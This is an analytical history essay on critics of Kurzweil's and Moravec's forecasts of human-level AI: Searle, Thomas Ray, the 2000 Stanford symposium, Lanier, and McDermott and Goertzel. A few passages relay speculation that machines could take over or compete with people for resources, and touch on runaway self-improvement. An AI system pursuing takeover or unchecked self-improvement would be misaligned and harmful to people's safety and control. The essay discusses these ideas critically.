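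Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had both noticed another awkward consequence of Moravec's theory. If a pattern of activity has a mind whenever it can be interpreted as having one, then the moving particles of a rock should have a mind too, under a sufficiently elaborate interpretation. Moravec accepted this, but wrote that such interpretations would be too complex for anyone to use, so those minds could never affect everyday life. McGinn found the last chapter of *Robot*, which Moravec had devoted to such ideas, "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec's position is consistent, but most people would take the conclusion that rocks have minds as a sign that the theory contains a mistake.

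Brooks, like Moravec, seems to have had little patience with Searle. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil quoted Brooks as calling the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, another critic of the forecasts, "a closet Searlean". Kurzweil took this to mean someone who assumes from the start that a computer cannot be conscious.

### Doubts about whether the machines would come

Other critics argued about feasibility. The *Ottawa Citizen* asked A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist who had worked in AI, to discuss the book with the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer. In their exchange, *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (Sawyer and Dewdney, 1999), Sawyer thought the book was brilliant, while Dewdney thought it was an adolescent fantasy. Dewdney said that nobody had made any real progress in imitating human intelligence since 1968, when Terry Winograd created SHRDLU, a program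 that followed typed English commands about toy blocks in a simulated world. He added that "radical" AI proponents such as Minsky and Moravec made up about 2 percent of the field and had no credibility outside their own circle.

Dewdney gave no source for the 2 percent. His remark is still one of the few public statements from this period about how AI researchers regarded Moravec, though he had left the field. A month earlier, Benjamin Kuipers, a leading AI researcher who chaired computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, had said that AI had made a lot of progress in ten years, but that the public missed it because other kinds of programming had absorbed the results. Both can be right, since Dewdney was talking only about imitating human intelligence. Even thirty years without progress would not refute Moravec, who expected little from computers so much weaker than a brain.

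Kuipers was speaking at a symposium at Indiana University on March 6, 1999, which drew more than 300 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, the symposium's organizer, Rob Kling, asked where superintelligent machines would come from: "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" He argued that companies wanted robot arms and programs for narrow jobs, and that their customers mostly suffered from computers that were too stupid. Kling was right about the market in 1999, but companies had little reason to ask for general-purpose intelligence when nobody could supply it, so the lack of demand is weak evidence of what they would buy once somebody could.

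Ian Hutchinson, a plasma physicist at MIT, attacked the curve of computing power itself in a journal for Christians in science. Hutchinson (2000) made three main criticisms:

- Exponential growth ends when resources run out. Kurzweil had retold the story of the servant who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Computers had doubled about 32 times, so Kurzweil announced that they were entering the second half of the board, where things get interesting. Hutchinson thought the obvious moral was that the doubling would have to stop.
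- Kurzweil had selected his data. He left out analog computers, which represent quantities by voltages or other physical magnitudes instead of digits. In the mid-twentieth century they solved certain equations about 100,000 times as fast, for the same money, as Kurzweil's curve allowed.
- Kurzweil listed predictions from his 1990 book that had come true but not the ones that had failed.

The criticism about data weakens Kurzweil's claim that computing had accelerated steadily since 1900 more than his date for hardware parity, which required only that the recent growth of digital chips continue. The chessboard criticism is also less serious than it looks. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 needed 23 more doublings, for a total of 55, and a chessboard allows 63. Growth must stop eventually, but Hutchinson gave no reason to think it would stop within those 23 doublings.

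Kurzweil answered this kind of doubt in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002). He wrote that the successor to each technology usually exists before the old one reaches its limit, as transistors did in a small market before vacuum tubes stopped shrinking. Hutchinson's complaint about the missing failures was fair, and it applies to anyone who cites past successes as a reason for trust.

### Thomas Ray and *Are We Spiritual Machines?*

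In 2002 the Discovery Institute, a Seattle organization best known for opposing Darwinian evolution, published *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*, a book of criticism with Kurzweil's replies. It grew out of a discussion at the 1998 technology conference Telecosm. The moderator recalled the discussion in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021).

Some of the contributors objected to materialism, the view that people are made only of matter. William Dembski, a philosopher and mathematician, wrote in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, an essay in the magazine *First Things*, that older materialists had at least accepted death, while materialists like Kurzweil also wanted the comforts of religion. His chapter in the book was a shortened version of that essay. Dembski acknowledged in *The Primacy of the First Person* that the magazine's readers would mostly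 have agreed with him already. Jay Richards, the book's editor, argued in the online discussion that people experience free choice directly and that a computer governed by algorithms could hardly have it.

Thomas Ray, the biologist who had created Tierra, a simulated world of evolving programs, made an engineering argument in his chapter, *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*. He distinguished three things that he thought people confused: a machine with as much computing power as a brain, a machine that performs as well as a person, and a machine that thinks like a person. He accepted that the computing power would come someday, but argued that performance depended on software, whose complexity did not follow Moore's law. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines of code, and space probes, chips and operating systems were failing at an alarming rate. Ray doubted that anyone could manage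 programs ten or a hundred times as large.

Kurzweil's best reply to this was based on the size of the human genome. In the online discussion he calculated that the genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 24 million after compression, and that roughly half of the compressed data describes the brain. The brain's starting design would therefore fit into about 12 million bytes, and learning would supply the rest. If so, the program for a mind might be smaller than an operating system. The neural networks that later came to dominate AI combine a fairly short program with a great deal of learning. But a short program can still be very hard to find, and we can't tell from the size of the genome how long the search would take.

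Thomas Ray was most confident that nobody could build an intelligent machine by copying a brain, which is how Kurzweil hoped to get the software. Brains are chemical organs. Some of their signals are packets of molecules delivered to a single connection, while others are gases and hormones that spread widely. Ray argued that a metal copy, with its different chemistry, could not do the same job, and that an engineer would first have to work out what each part does and then find another mechanism that does it. This is a strong argument against copying a brain without understanding it, and Kurzweil had been inconsistent about whether understanding was necessary. It is weaker against Kurzweil's plan to learn how the brain works and build something equivalent. Ray called that plan impossible but did not show that the chemistry could not be modeled.

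Thomas Ray expected any digital intelligence to be as alien to people as the digital medium itself. He imagined robots that had never seen living things being shown a flask of methane, ammonia and water. They might design molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons. He therefore regarded the Turing test as a distraction. He had no confident forecast of his own. He hoped that evolution might produce intelligence inside computers, but admitted that his evolving programs had never contained more than a few thousand bits of genetic information.

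Critics who agreed that Kurzweil was wrong sometimes contradicted one another. Kurzweil had written that a quantum event stays undecided until a conscious being observes it. Ray and Hutchinson called this a misunderstanding, and Ray pointed out that an unconscious measuring device is enough to decide the event. Dewdney accepted Kurzweil's claim and used it to argue that computers might never be conscious.

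### Dates and dangers

The feasibility objections bear directly on the dates. If Ray was right about software, human-level AI could come long after hardware parity, or never.

Searle's objection does not affect Kurzweil's dates. The Chinese room argument assumes a program that answers questions as well as a native speaker, which is what passing the Turing test requires. Dewdney, by contrast, thought an unconscious computer might pass the test for a while but would eventually seem "not quite all 'there'". That would affect the forecast, but he did not explain why a lack of consciousness should show in what a machine types.

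Even Kurzweil's forecast about consciousness is mostly compatible with Searle's argument. He told the online discussion in 2002 that people would come to accept machines as conscious, and called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". People could accept the machines as conscious and be mistaken. If Searle is right, the people harmed most would be those who upload their minds, because they would die and leave behind programs that claim to be them.

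Capable machines would still be dangerous even if Searle was right that they have no minds. He dismissed Deep Blue by comparing it to a steel robot that could carry a football past any human tackler, which he thought would mean nothing for human football. But such a robot could injure anyone in its way. It would not need desires to do so, just as Deep Blue, on Searle's account, beat Kasparov without wanting to win.

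Penrose had made this point in the same magazine in 1990, when he warned that Moravec's robots might take over without being conscious. Searle did not conclude from his own concession that machines might take over. He noted that Kurzweil foresaw no conflict between people and machines, then questioned whether the machines would have minds.

Sawyer came closer to saying that the danger would be the same if Searle was right, but he did not say it outright, and neither did Dewdney, Kuipers or Hutchinson. Sawyer thought human thought was probably not computation, but he called Kurzweil "too Pollyannish" and expected that if anyone built machines that could outthink people, the two would come into conflict and people would lose. Dewdney tended to agree, then changed the subject to consciousness. Kuipers, at Indiana, compared knowing how to build such machines to knowing how to split atoms, which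 did not oblige anyone to build a nuclear arsenal. Hutchinson accepted that computers might pass the Turing test and urged Christians to prepare for the ethical problems.

Thomas Ray instead proposed a network of wildlife reserves in cyberspace, where programs could evolve on spare computer time without human direction. He expected any intelligence that emerged there to complement human abilities. But Moravec, who looked forward to being replaced by machines, had told *Wired* in 1995 that machines evolving without supervision would eventually want the Earth's material.

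Brooks moderated a later debate between Kurzweil and the computer scientist David Gelernter, where he distinguished building superintelligent machines from building conscious ones (*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*). Under this distinction, a machine could be a superintelligent "zombie", the philosophers' word for something that acts like a person but has no experience. Editors continued to treat the subject as one for philosophers of mind. In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", Searle's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink people (*John R. Searle*).

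## The Stanford symposium of April 2000 and the argument over software

On April 1, 2000, Douglas Hofstadter brought Kurzweil and Moravec to Stanford for a public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" He wanted to discuss their forecasts without returning to Searle's question of whether a machine could think at all. The speakers mostly argued about whether anyone could write the software and whether it would be safe to try.

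### Why Hofstadter called it

Hofstadter taught cognitive science at Indiana University and was famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and music. He had already organized five public symposia at Stanford in fall 1997, under the title *Are Computers Approaching Human-Level Creativity?* (Hofstadter, 1997), because some recent AI programs had struck him. The largest was about musical composition, and much of it concerned a program by David Cope that imitated composers' styles, according to Stanford University.

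By 2000 Hofstadter had two books to respond to, Kurzweil's and Moravec's. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the organizers' announcement of the symposium to a mailing list. The organizers called Kurzweil and Moravec "distinguished computer scientists" and said their books were "not the works of crackpots", since the national press had reviewed them at the highest levels and often favorably. But they also found the scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". Hofstadter wanted to treat these ideas with the seriousness they deserved, though he held the event on April Fools' Day and the organizers told readers to take the date as they liked. The sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy and the business school's futurist club. The computer science department probably would not have sponsored the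 debate if its members had thought the subject unworthy of discussion, though sponsorship did not mean they agreed with either side.

Between 700 and 800 people came, more than the room could hold, by the estimate in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report by a man who had driven 250 miles to be there. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Holland, of the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, which improve a program's answers by mutation and selection. Four panelists joined them:

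- John Koza, who had extended Holland's idea to breeding whole programs
- Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist working on nanotechnology, the design of machines with molecule-sized parts
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*
- Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who searched for signals from other civilizations

Hofstadter told the audience that he had chosen the panel to favor one side. Linksvayer (2000), in *Hofstadter Symposium*, explained that Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The symposium is therefore a poor guide to how many experts thought human-level AI possible. The doubts that the speakers raised are more interesting, however, because they can't be attributed to that belief.

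### What Kurzweil, Moravec, Kelly and Drake said

Kurzweil talked about exponential growth in computing. Moravec said that Kurzweil had covered most of what he would have said, and that they differed mainly over how machine intelligence would be achieved. Kurzweil expected it to come from studying and simulating the brain, while Moravec expected it to develop through successive generations of household robots over thirty or forty years.

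Kelly answered no to the title question, taking it one word at a time, starting from the end. He later posted the text on The Technium as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* His main argument was about the word "replace". He said new species seldom replace old ones. They usually find a new niche among existing species, which is why the world has about two million of them, and he expected machine minds to do the same. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but nobody feels threatened by it, because it is a different kind of intelligence. He thought most AIs would be like that, closer to artificial aliens than to artificial people.

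This is a decent argument against the idea that machines will compete for exactly the life people lead now, but it doesn't show that people are safe. Human beings have wiped out many species whose niches they never wanted, usually by taking their land. The wild machines that Moravec had described to *Wired* could do the same to people without resembling them. Kelly also liked Moravec's description of robots as children and drew a more practical lesson from it than Moravec did. Since parents have to let their children go, Kelly argued, people should train robots to be good citizens before letting them go.

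Drake mostly talked about the search for extraterrestrial signals. He showed a cartoon of an alien correcting his equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy.

### Joy's alarm and Moravec's answer

Joy had just published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of these technologies, and at Stanford he argued that people should give up the most dangerous ones. He worried most about engineered diseases, which a few malicious people might soon be able to make at home. One listener understood him to put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy pointed to arms-control treaties as a model and mentioned making companies strictly liable for harm, but gave few details.

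Merkle thought the bigger risk was falling behind, because if responsible people didn't do the research, someone with worse intentions would. As a safeguard against runaway nanomachines, he proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no complete instructions and act only on orders sent from outside. A stray machine then couldn't keep copying itself, but anyone who took over the transmitter could send bad orders. Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and The Integrity Papers' reporter thought Merkle dodged the question.

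Moravec gave Joy the fullest answer. He said of these technologies that "the possibility of stopping them is essentially zero", because they need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale. He argued that competition makes them even harder to stop, since a company that improves one process slightly grows at the expense of its rivals. He recalled the slogan "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japan.

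He expected defenses to evolve instead. The first living things had no immune systems and acquired them only after other organisms began to eat them. Society had adapted to explosives in a similar way. Anyone can learn to make a fertilizer bomb, and some people do, but institutions have developed to limit the damage. If someone released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", he said, but a thousand times as many people would work to stop it as had created it. Nanotechnology might cancel out biotechnology, and robotics could "evade both", because a person who had become a machine could not catch a disease.

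Moravec's comparison to the immune system is awkward because immune systems evolved through the deaths of organisms that lacked them. A defense that develops by trial and error can't help against something that kills everyone the first time. His thousandfold advantage in researchers would also matter only if they finished their work before the disease had spread. His last line of defense, becoming a machine, would save only people who had already stopped being biological, which many of Joy's supporters wanted to avoid.

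He was also not quite consistent about who would do the damage. He argued that nobody could stop the technologies because small groups could develop them, but he thought the most likely source of an engineered disease was a well-funded military laboratory. Governments can at least try to control such laboratories by treaty, as Joy was suggesting. Moravec's point about competition is much stronger, and Joy had no real answer to it. A country that gives up a profitable technology needs some assurance that its rivals have given it up too.

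Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy announced he was giving up all work on hardware and software, in case it harmed the world. The audience laughed, but about half an hour later, according to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

### Holland, Koza and the missing theory

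Holland spoke briefly and made what was probably the most important objection of the day. He said that scientists understood intelligence only very slightly and would not get far without a much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, which everyone agreed would be wonderful to have. Governments had spent billions of dollars on it over five decades, but in his view the theory was still not good enough to make it work.

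This is the software objection, that faster hardware does not bring human-level AI because the missing part is the program. McCarthy had made it against Moravec in 1976. It carried extra weight coming from Holland, who had spent his career getting computers to adapt and did not object to the goal. Fusion is a fair example of a technology that money and demand could not speed up. But Holland's own work provides a good reply to him. A genetic algorithm can find a solution that its programmer doesn't understand, and natural evolution produced intelligence without any theory. A theory would help, but it may not be necessary if enough computing power is available for the search.

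Koza had repeatedly used genetic programming to evolve programs for small pieces of human perception or thought, each perhaps equal to about a second of brain activity. One listener, who admitted his account was hazy, reported that each took about 10^15 operations, or months on an ordinary PC. If every second's worth of ability takes that much computation to discover, searching for a whole mind looks hopeless. Kurzweil answered that his speech recognition software had to learn only once and could then be copied without limit. He was right, and Koza's figure is therefore little guide to the computation needed to run a mind. But the first copy still has to be discovered, and neither Moravec nor Kurzweil included the computation for that search when he forecast the date of adequate hardware.

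Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law also applied to software. When Holland asked him about this during the discussion, Kurzweil mentioned only that programmers had better development tools.

An audience member asked whether people who knew how to build an intelligent machine a hundred years from now would be able to run it on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both said no, because those computers lacked the storage and the speed. Too little storage could prevent the machine from running, but too little speed should only make it slow, as McCarthy had pointed out to Moravec decades earlier. Another questioner brought up a robot that walked using only twelve transistors in an analog circuit, while robots with powerful digital computers could barely walk. Moravec replied that tiny digital computers would probably be cheaper in the end, even if they had to be very complex.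 He may have been right, but the robot is an example of a good idea replacing a great deal of hardware, and Moravec's charts could not be used to predict when the next such idea would come.

### Lanier's planet of help desks

Holland had only a few minutes, but later that year Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, worked out a different version of the software objection in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). The essay attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and thought were common among his friends and colleagues. Most of the essay is about whether people are merely patterns of information, but he asked readers to judge separately his claim that forecasters had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

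Lanier accepted Moore's law. He thought a computer a million times as fast as his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and he did not think it silly to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever a brain does. But programmers had not learned to write software much better as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of his field. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the new hardware provides.

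His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, and the same job now had to run overnight. He gave several reasons why this kind of thing happens:

- Many jobs grow faster than the data. Doubling the size of a problem often much more than doubles the work.
- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the data queued up like cars at a bridge.
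- Software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so one small incompatibility can stop a whole system, and large programs are full of old code that newer code has to fit.
- Programmers are always in a hurry, partly because the hardware keeps changing, and they leave problems for whoever comes next.

The first of these depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times as fast can handle a problem only a thousand times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with each unit added to the problem, the same computer can handle only about twenty more units.

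Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid these problems by letting software improve itself. They imagined a neural network that would grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier doubted this because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He had enjoyed working on evolving software himself, but noted that more than a decade of such research had produced impressive isolated results and nothing that improved software in general.

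So he expected a different future from Kurzweil's. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be busy looking after computers, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks".

Holland thought nobody knew what program to write, whereas Lanier thought that even people who roughly knew would fail to build it, because large programs collapse under their own complexity. Thomas Ray made much the same argument two years later. Lanier didn't know whether software was unwieldy by nature or only because people wrote it badly, and he called this the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts had any credibility. His evidence came almost entirely from software that people write by hand, line by line. It is good evidence that nobody would produce a mind by writing a larger program of the same kind as Windows.

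### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil and Lanier spoke one after the other at a technology event in Atlanta while the essay was still under discussion. Lanier then wrote *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), in which he asked whether Kurzweil's exponential curves predicted anything or merely connected points Kurzweil had picked. Kurzweil answered both pieces in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He said that adding more points had only made the curves clearer, and he accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate how far their field will advance.

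He illustrated it with the human genome. He wrote that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. If the amount transcribed doubled each year, the job would take a little over thirteen years. But those biochemists already knew how to read DNA and only needed to do it faster, while Holland's complaint was that nobody knew how to build human-level AI even slowly.

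On software itself, Kurzweil's main exhibit came from his own business:

| Speech recognition software | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | no | yes |
| Time needed to train it | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Accuracy | relatively poor | dramatically better |

After sixteen years, a dollar bought 10,000 times as many words of speech-recognition vocabulary, a doubling about every fourteen months. That is impressive, and it refutes the claim that software never improves. Lanier hadn't made that claim, however, and had named speech recognition as one of the things that had got better.

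The improvement is also suspiciously fast, close to the rate at which Kurzweil thought *hardware* was improving. In the same reply he estimated that the productivity of software development doubled only about every six years, which would have raised it about sixfold between 1985 and 2001. Much of the rest of the improvement presumably came from faster chips, cheaper memory, and sales to far more people. So the prices are better evidence for Moravec's view, that some programs improve when the machines do, than for a Moore's law of software. They also concern a narrow task whose goal everyone understood.

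Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubles every six years is more useful than his prices. He based it on forty years of developing software: three or four people on his staff could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If the trend continued, a programmer in 2030 would get nearly thirty times as much done as one in 2001. Hardware doubling every year would improve about 500 million times over the same period, a difference Lanier could have cited to support his own argument. Whether a thirtyfold gain would be enough depends on how much work the program for a mind requires, which nobody knew.

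Kurzweil's other arguments were better than the one about prices. He pointed out that large programs aren't always fragile and gave the software that lands airplanes as an example. He also argued that badly scaling algorithms cannot be a fatal problem for intelligence, because the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. Whatever the brain does must therefore be possible with a limited amount of computing. This is a strong reply to Lanier's point about scaling, but it doesn't answer Holland, since the brain's example shows that a solution exists without showing how to find it.

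For the software, Kurzweil again relied on studying the brain, and he complained that Lanier, like Searle, had ignored this part of his case. Lloyd Watts, whose work on hearing Kurzweil later used to estimate the brain's computing power, had modeled more than a dozen of the brain's auditory regions in software. When Watts put these models at the front of a speech recognition system, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Modeling a dozen regions that serve a single sense is a real start, but it is weak evidence for that schedule. Kurzweil again accused the brain scientists who disagreed of being too close to their work, which is an unsatisfying reply because they are the ones who know how hard the next region is to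 model.

Kurzweil also denied that anyone would have to write a mind by hand. In pattern recognition, his own field, programmers set up a system that organizes itself and often behaves in subtle ways they could not have predicted. Its complexity comes from learning, so it avoids the brittleness of hand-written rules. This was the best point in his reply. Lanier had dismissed learning systems in a paragraph, but the neural networks that later came to dominate AI used learning to get around much of the difficulty he had raised. Their builders did not, however, have to model the brain region by region first.

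Kurzweil also corrected Lanier's account of his forecast, which had combined several dates into a single "criticality" in about 2020. Kurzweil expected only the hardware by then. He expected the software a decade later, and did not expect machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence until perhaps 2040 or 2050.

### The Stanford poll that Kurzweil remembers

In later years Kurzweil often said that Stanford had called a conference because of his 1999 forecast, and that the AI experts who came had agreed that human-level AI was about a century away. He told the story with different details each time, in 2016 on a panel in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, in 2022 on Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, in 2024 in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, and in March 2025 in a Barcelona speech that appears in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), an online collection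 of transcripts.

| Told in | Date of the conference | Who came | How far off | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not given | AI experts | hundreds of years, if ever | 25% |
| 2022 | 1999 | AI experts from around the world | 100 years on average | 20% |
| 2024 | not given | about 1,000 people from around the world | 100 years on average | nobody |
| 2025 | 2000 | several hundred AI experts | 100 years | about 20%, by implication |

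Another version, in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, also has 1,000 people at the conference and an estimate of 100 years.

Several hundred people attended Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford in 2000, which was held partly because of Kurzweil's book. It was free and open to anybody, so they were a general audience rather than a gathering of experts. The program had nine people, including Hofstadter, and four of them were an astronomer, a magazine editor, a nanotechnologist and the chief scientist of a computer company. The announcement promised audience participation in the last third of the afternoon but not a vote, and the surviving reports by people who attended don't mention one. Somebody may have asked for a show of hands, but it would have measured only the opinion of that audience.

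Parts of Kurzweil's story are wrong whichever event he had in mind. He said on the podcast that this was the first time anyone had polled AI experts around the world on the question, but Donald Michie had published the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists long before. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, lists that survey as by far the earliest. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey from before 2005, and he would probably have come across one that covered several hundred experts at Stanford.

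Kurzweil also told Science Friday that nobody at the conference expected human-level AI within thirty years, and in Barcelona he said he had been the only one who did. But at the symposium Moravec, speaking on the same stage, said his robots would reach human level in thirty or forty years, and that the other speakers had been talking about roughly the same time scale.

Kurzweil may be remembering another meeting, or several at once. In 2016 he described both the Stanford symposium and the 2006 Dartmouth conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, one after the other, so he wasn't simply confusing the two. The figure of a hundred years might have come from the symposium's title, which included the year 2100. He could still be right that most AI researchers in 2000 expected a long wait, and Holland and Koza were doubtful. But without a record of the poll, his story can't count as evidence of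 what the field believed. It also leaves out Moravec, who had been making nearly the same forecast for longer than Kurzweil had.

### Hofstadter's verdict

At the end of the symposium, Hofstadter told The Integrity Papers' reporter that he had heard nothing new of the kind he had hoped for. Some years later, in an interview with *American Scientist* about his book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he said that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones, as if someone had put good food and dog excrement through a blender. He called the result "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" and said the two were very hard to separate because Kurzweil and Moravec were smart people.

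That was also why he had got involved, though he found their world unsavory in many ways. He found their proposals confusing, and a confusing idea from intelligent people needs sorting out in a way that plain nonsense does not. His verdict is more useful than Dewdney's "adolescent fantasy", but he did little of the sorting in the interview and didn't say which ideas he thought were good.

He had deliberately left the singularity out of *I Am a Strange Loop*. Asked why, he said that the subject "sort of disgusts me" and that he did not want to deal with science-fiction scenarios. His book was about what a human being is and what the word "I" refers to, and he was writing for people alive now, who still had bodies. He did not think AI at the level of the forecasts was near. He conceded that his questions might be out of date in thirty years, when everyone might be software.

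Hofstadter was franker about his feelings when the reviewer Tal Cohen interviewed him in September 2007. Cohen published the English version as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (Cohen, 2008). The passages in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* show that he was relieved by AI's slow progress. He said that if researchers had come close to human intelligence within a few decades, he would have feared that human minds were not deep and lost respect for humanity. He supposed that they would succeed eventually but did not want to be around for it. Kurzweil's optimism about machines seemed to him "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". In a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he added that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, it "would spell the end of human life".

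These arguments don't show when human-level AI will arrive. A mind could be as subtle as Hofstadter believed and still be easier to build than he hoped. Pattie Maes had suspected that the men who predicted uploading chose dates that would let them live forever. One could suspect Hofstadter of the opposite wish, since he said openly that he wanted machines to stay stupid. To his credit, he later changed his mind about how far off human-level machines were, though he still disliked the prospect.

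## The Singularity Is Near, 2005: the answer in AI's own journals and meetings

While Hofstadter was keeping the singularity out of his own book, AI's leading research journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, published twenty pages on it. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticized *The Singularity Is Near* there in 2006. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general-purpose AI himself, replied the following year. Kurzweil also presented his forecast in person at two of the meetings marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, both in the same week of July 2006.

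### McDermott's three criticisms

McDermott was not hostile to the goal. In an earlier book, *Mind and Mechanism*, he had argued that minds, including conscious ones, are a matter of computation, so Kurzweil could not answer him as he had answered Searle. McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, examined the reasoning behind the forecast. Proulx (2007), who summarized Goertzel's reply for a website on cognitive science, lists three of McDermott's criticisms:

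1. Kurzweil gives no proof that an AI singularity is upon us.
2. Even if scientists succeed in scanning a brain into a computer, they still won't understand human intelligence.
3. Kurzweil expects machines to increase their abilities without limit, which is unrealistic.

Kurzweil had put a date on his forecast, so a reader could fairly ask what supported it, even if proof is a lot to ask of any forecast. His charts supported the date of hardware parity but not the extra decade he allowed for software. The lack of proof therefore counts much more against the 2029 date than against human-level AI in general.

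The criticism about scanning concerns brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's activity in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Thomas Ray had argued that such a copy would not work, because a computer lacks the brain's chemistry. McDermott's criticism applies even if the copy works. But a working emulation would already be human-level AI, whether or not anyone understood it, since it could do any intellectual work the original person could. The lack of understanding would matter later, when somebody had to design a mind better than a human one, because engineers could not easily redesign an emulation without knowing how it worked. They could still run it faster or make a million copies of it, and that alone would change the world a good deal.

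McDermott was right that machines can't improve without limit, since nothing physical grows forever, but Kurzweil had said much the same in his 2005 appendix. Where the limit lies matters more. Self-improving machines will soon stall if it is only slightly above human ability, but a limit a million times higher will do little to reassure people.

How fast the machines approach the limit depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Suppose a machine takes a month to find its first improvement. If each later improvement takes a tenth less time than the one before, the machine can make any number of them within ten months. If each instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 85 years. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns assumes something like the first case. A skeptic about runaway improvement needs a reason to expect something like the second,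 which the finiteness of the universe doesn't provide.

### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel wanted researchers to treat general intelligence as an ordinary scientific goal. He thought the field had retreated into narrow problems partly because of its overoptimistic promises and partly because basic abilities such as perception had proved hard to model. He saw no reason to keep general intelligence at the margins of AI, since physicists look for unified theories and engineers work on quantum computers without knowing when they will succeed. He called the goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He avoided "strong AI" because Searle had used it for a claim about consciousness, and "human-level AI" because the human level is hard to define and may not be the highest.

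Goertzel conceded much of McDermott's point about proof. By Proulx's account, Goertzel found long-range prediction of AGI very hard and thought Kurzweil too confident. Because people tend to be overconfident, he wanted Kurzweil to give his dates with confidence intervals, ranges wide enough to show how uncertain they were. Kurzweil had given a fifty-year range in 1990 but had since abandoned it.

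Goertzel also proposed that AI researchers, technology writers and business and social leaders work out a set of specific futures together. His own set included steady incremental progress, a dead end and several kinds of singularity, one named after Kurzweil and another after Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Planners use sets of scenarios like this when they can't confidently assign probabilities, and the method is good for noticing possibilities. It can't replace the confidence intervals, because such a broad list will fit almost any outcome.

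Goertzel was more willing to defend Kurzweil on brain emulation. He summed up Kurzweil's route as scanning human brains, building emulations from the scans, studying the emulations and then creating AI systems that could improve themselves. On this route, scientists don't need to understand intelligence before they scan a brain, because they learn about it from the emulation. This is a reasonable answer to McDermott. Researchers could stop an emulation, change one connection and run it again from the same moment, which nobody can do with a living brain. But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. Researchers can now inspect every number inside a neural network and still struggle to explain much of what it does.

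Goertzel also thought emulation was only one possible route. He suggested raising AI programs in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people move around as animated figures. The first programs would be talking parrots, each with its own knowledge and habits, a program for learning language from context, and a built-in motive to use words correctly. Thousands of people would teach the parrots by chatting with them. Later programs could take human form, perhaps beginning as babies. They would lack the biases that human infants are born with but would have far more teachers. Goertzel thought this approach might succeed before anyone emulated a whole human brain.

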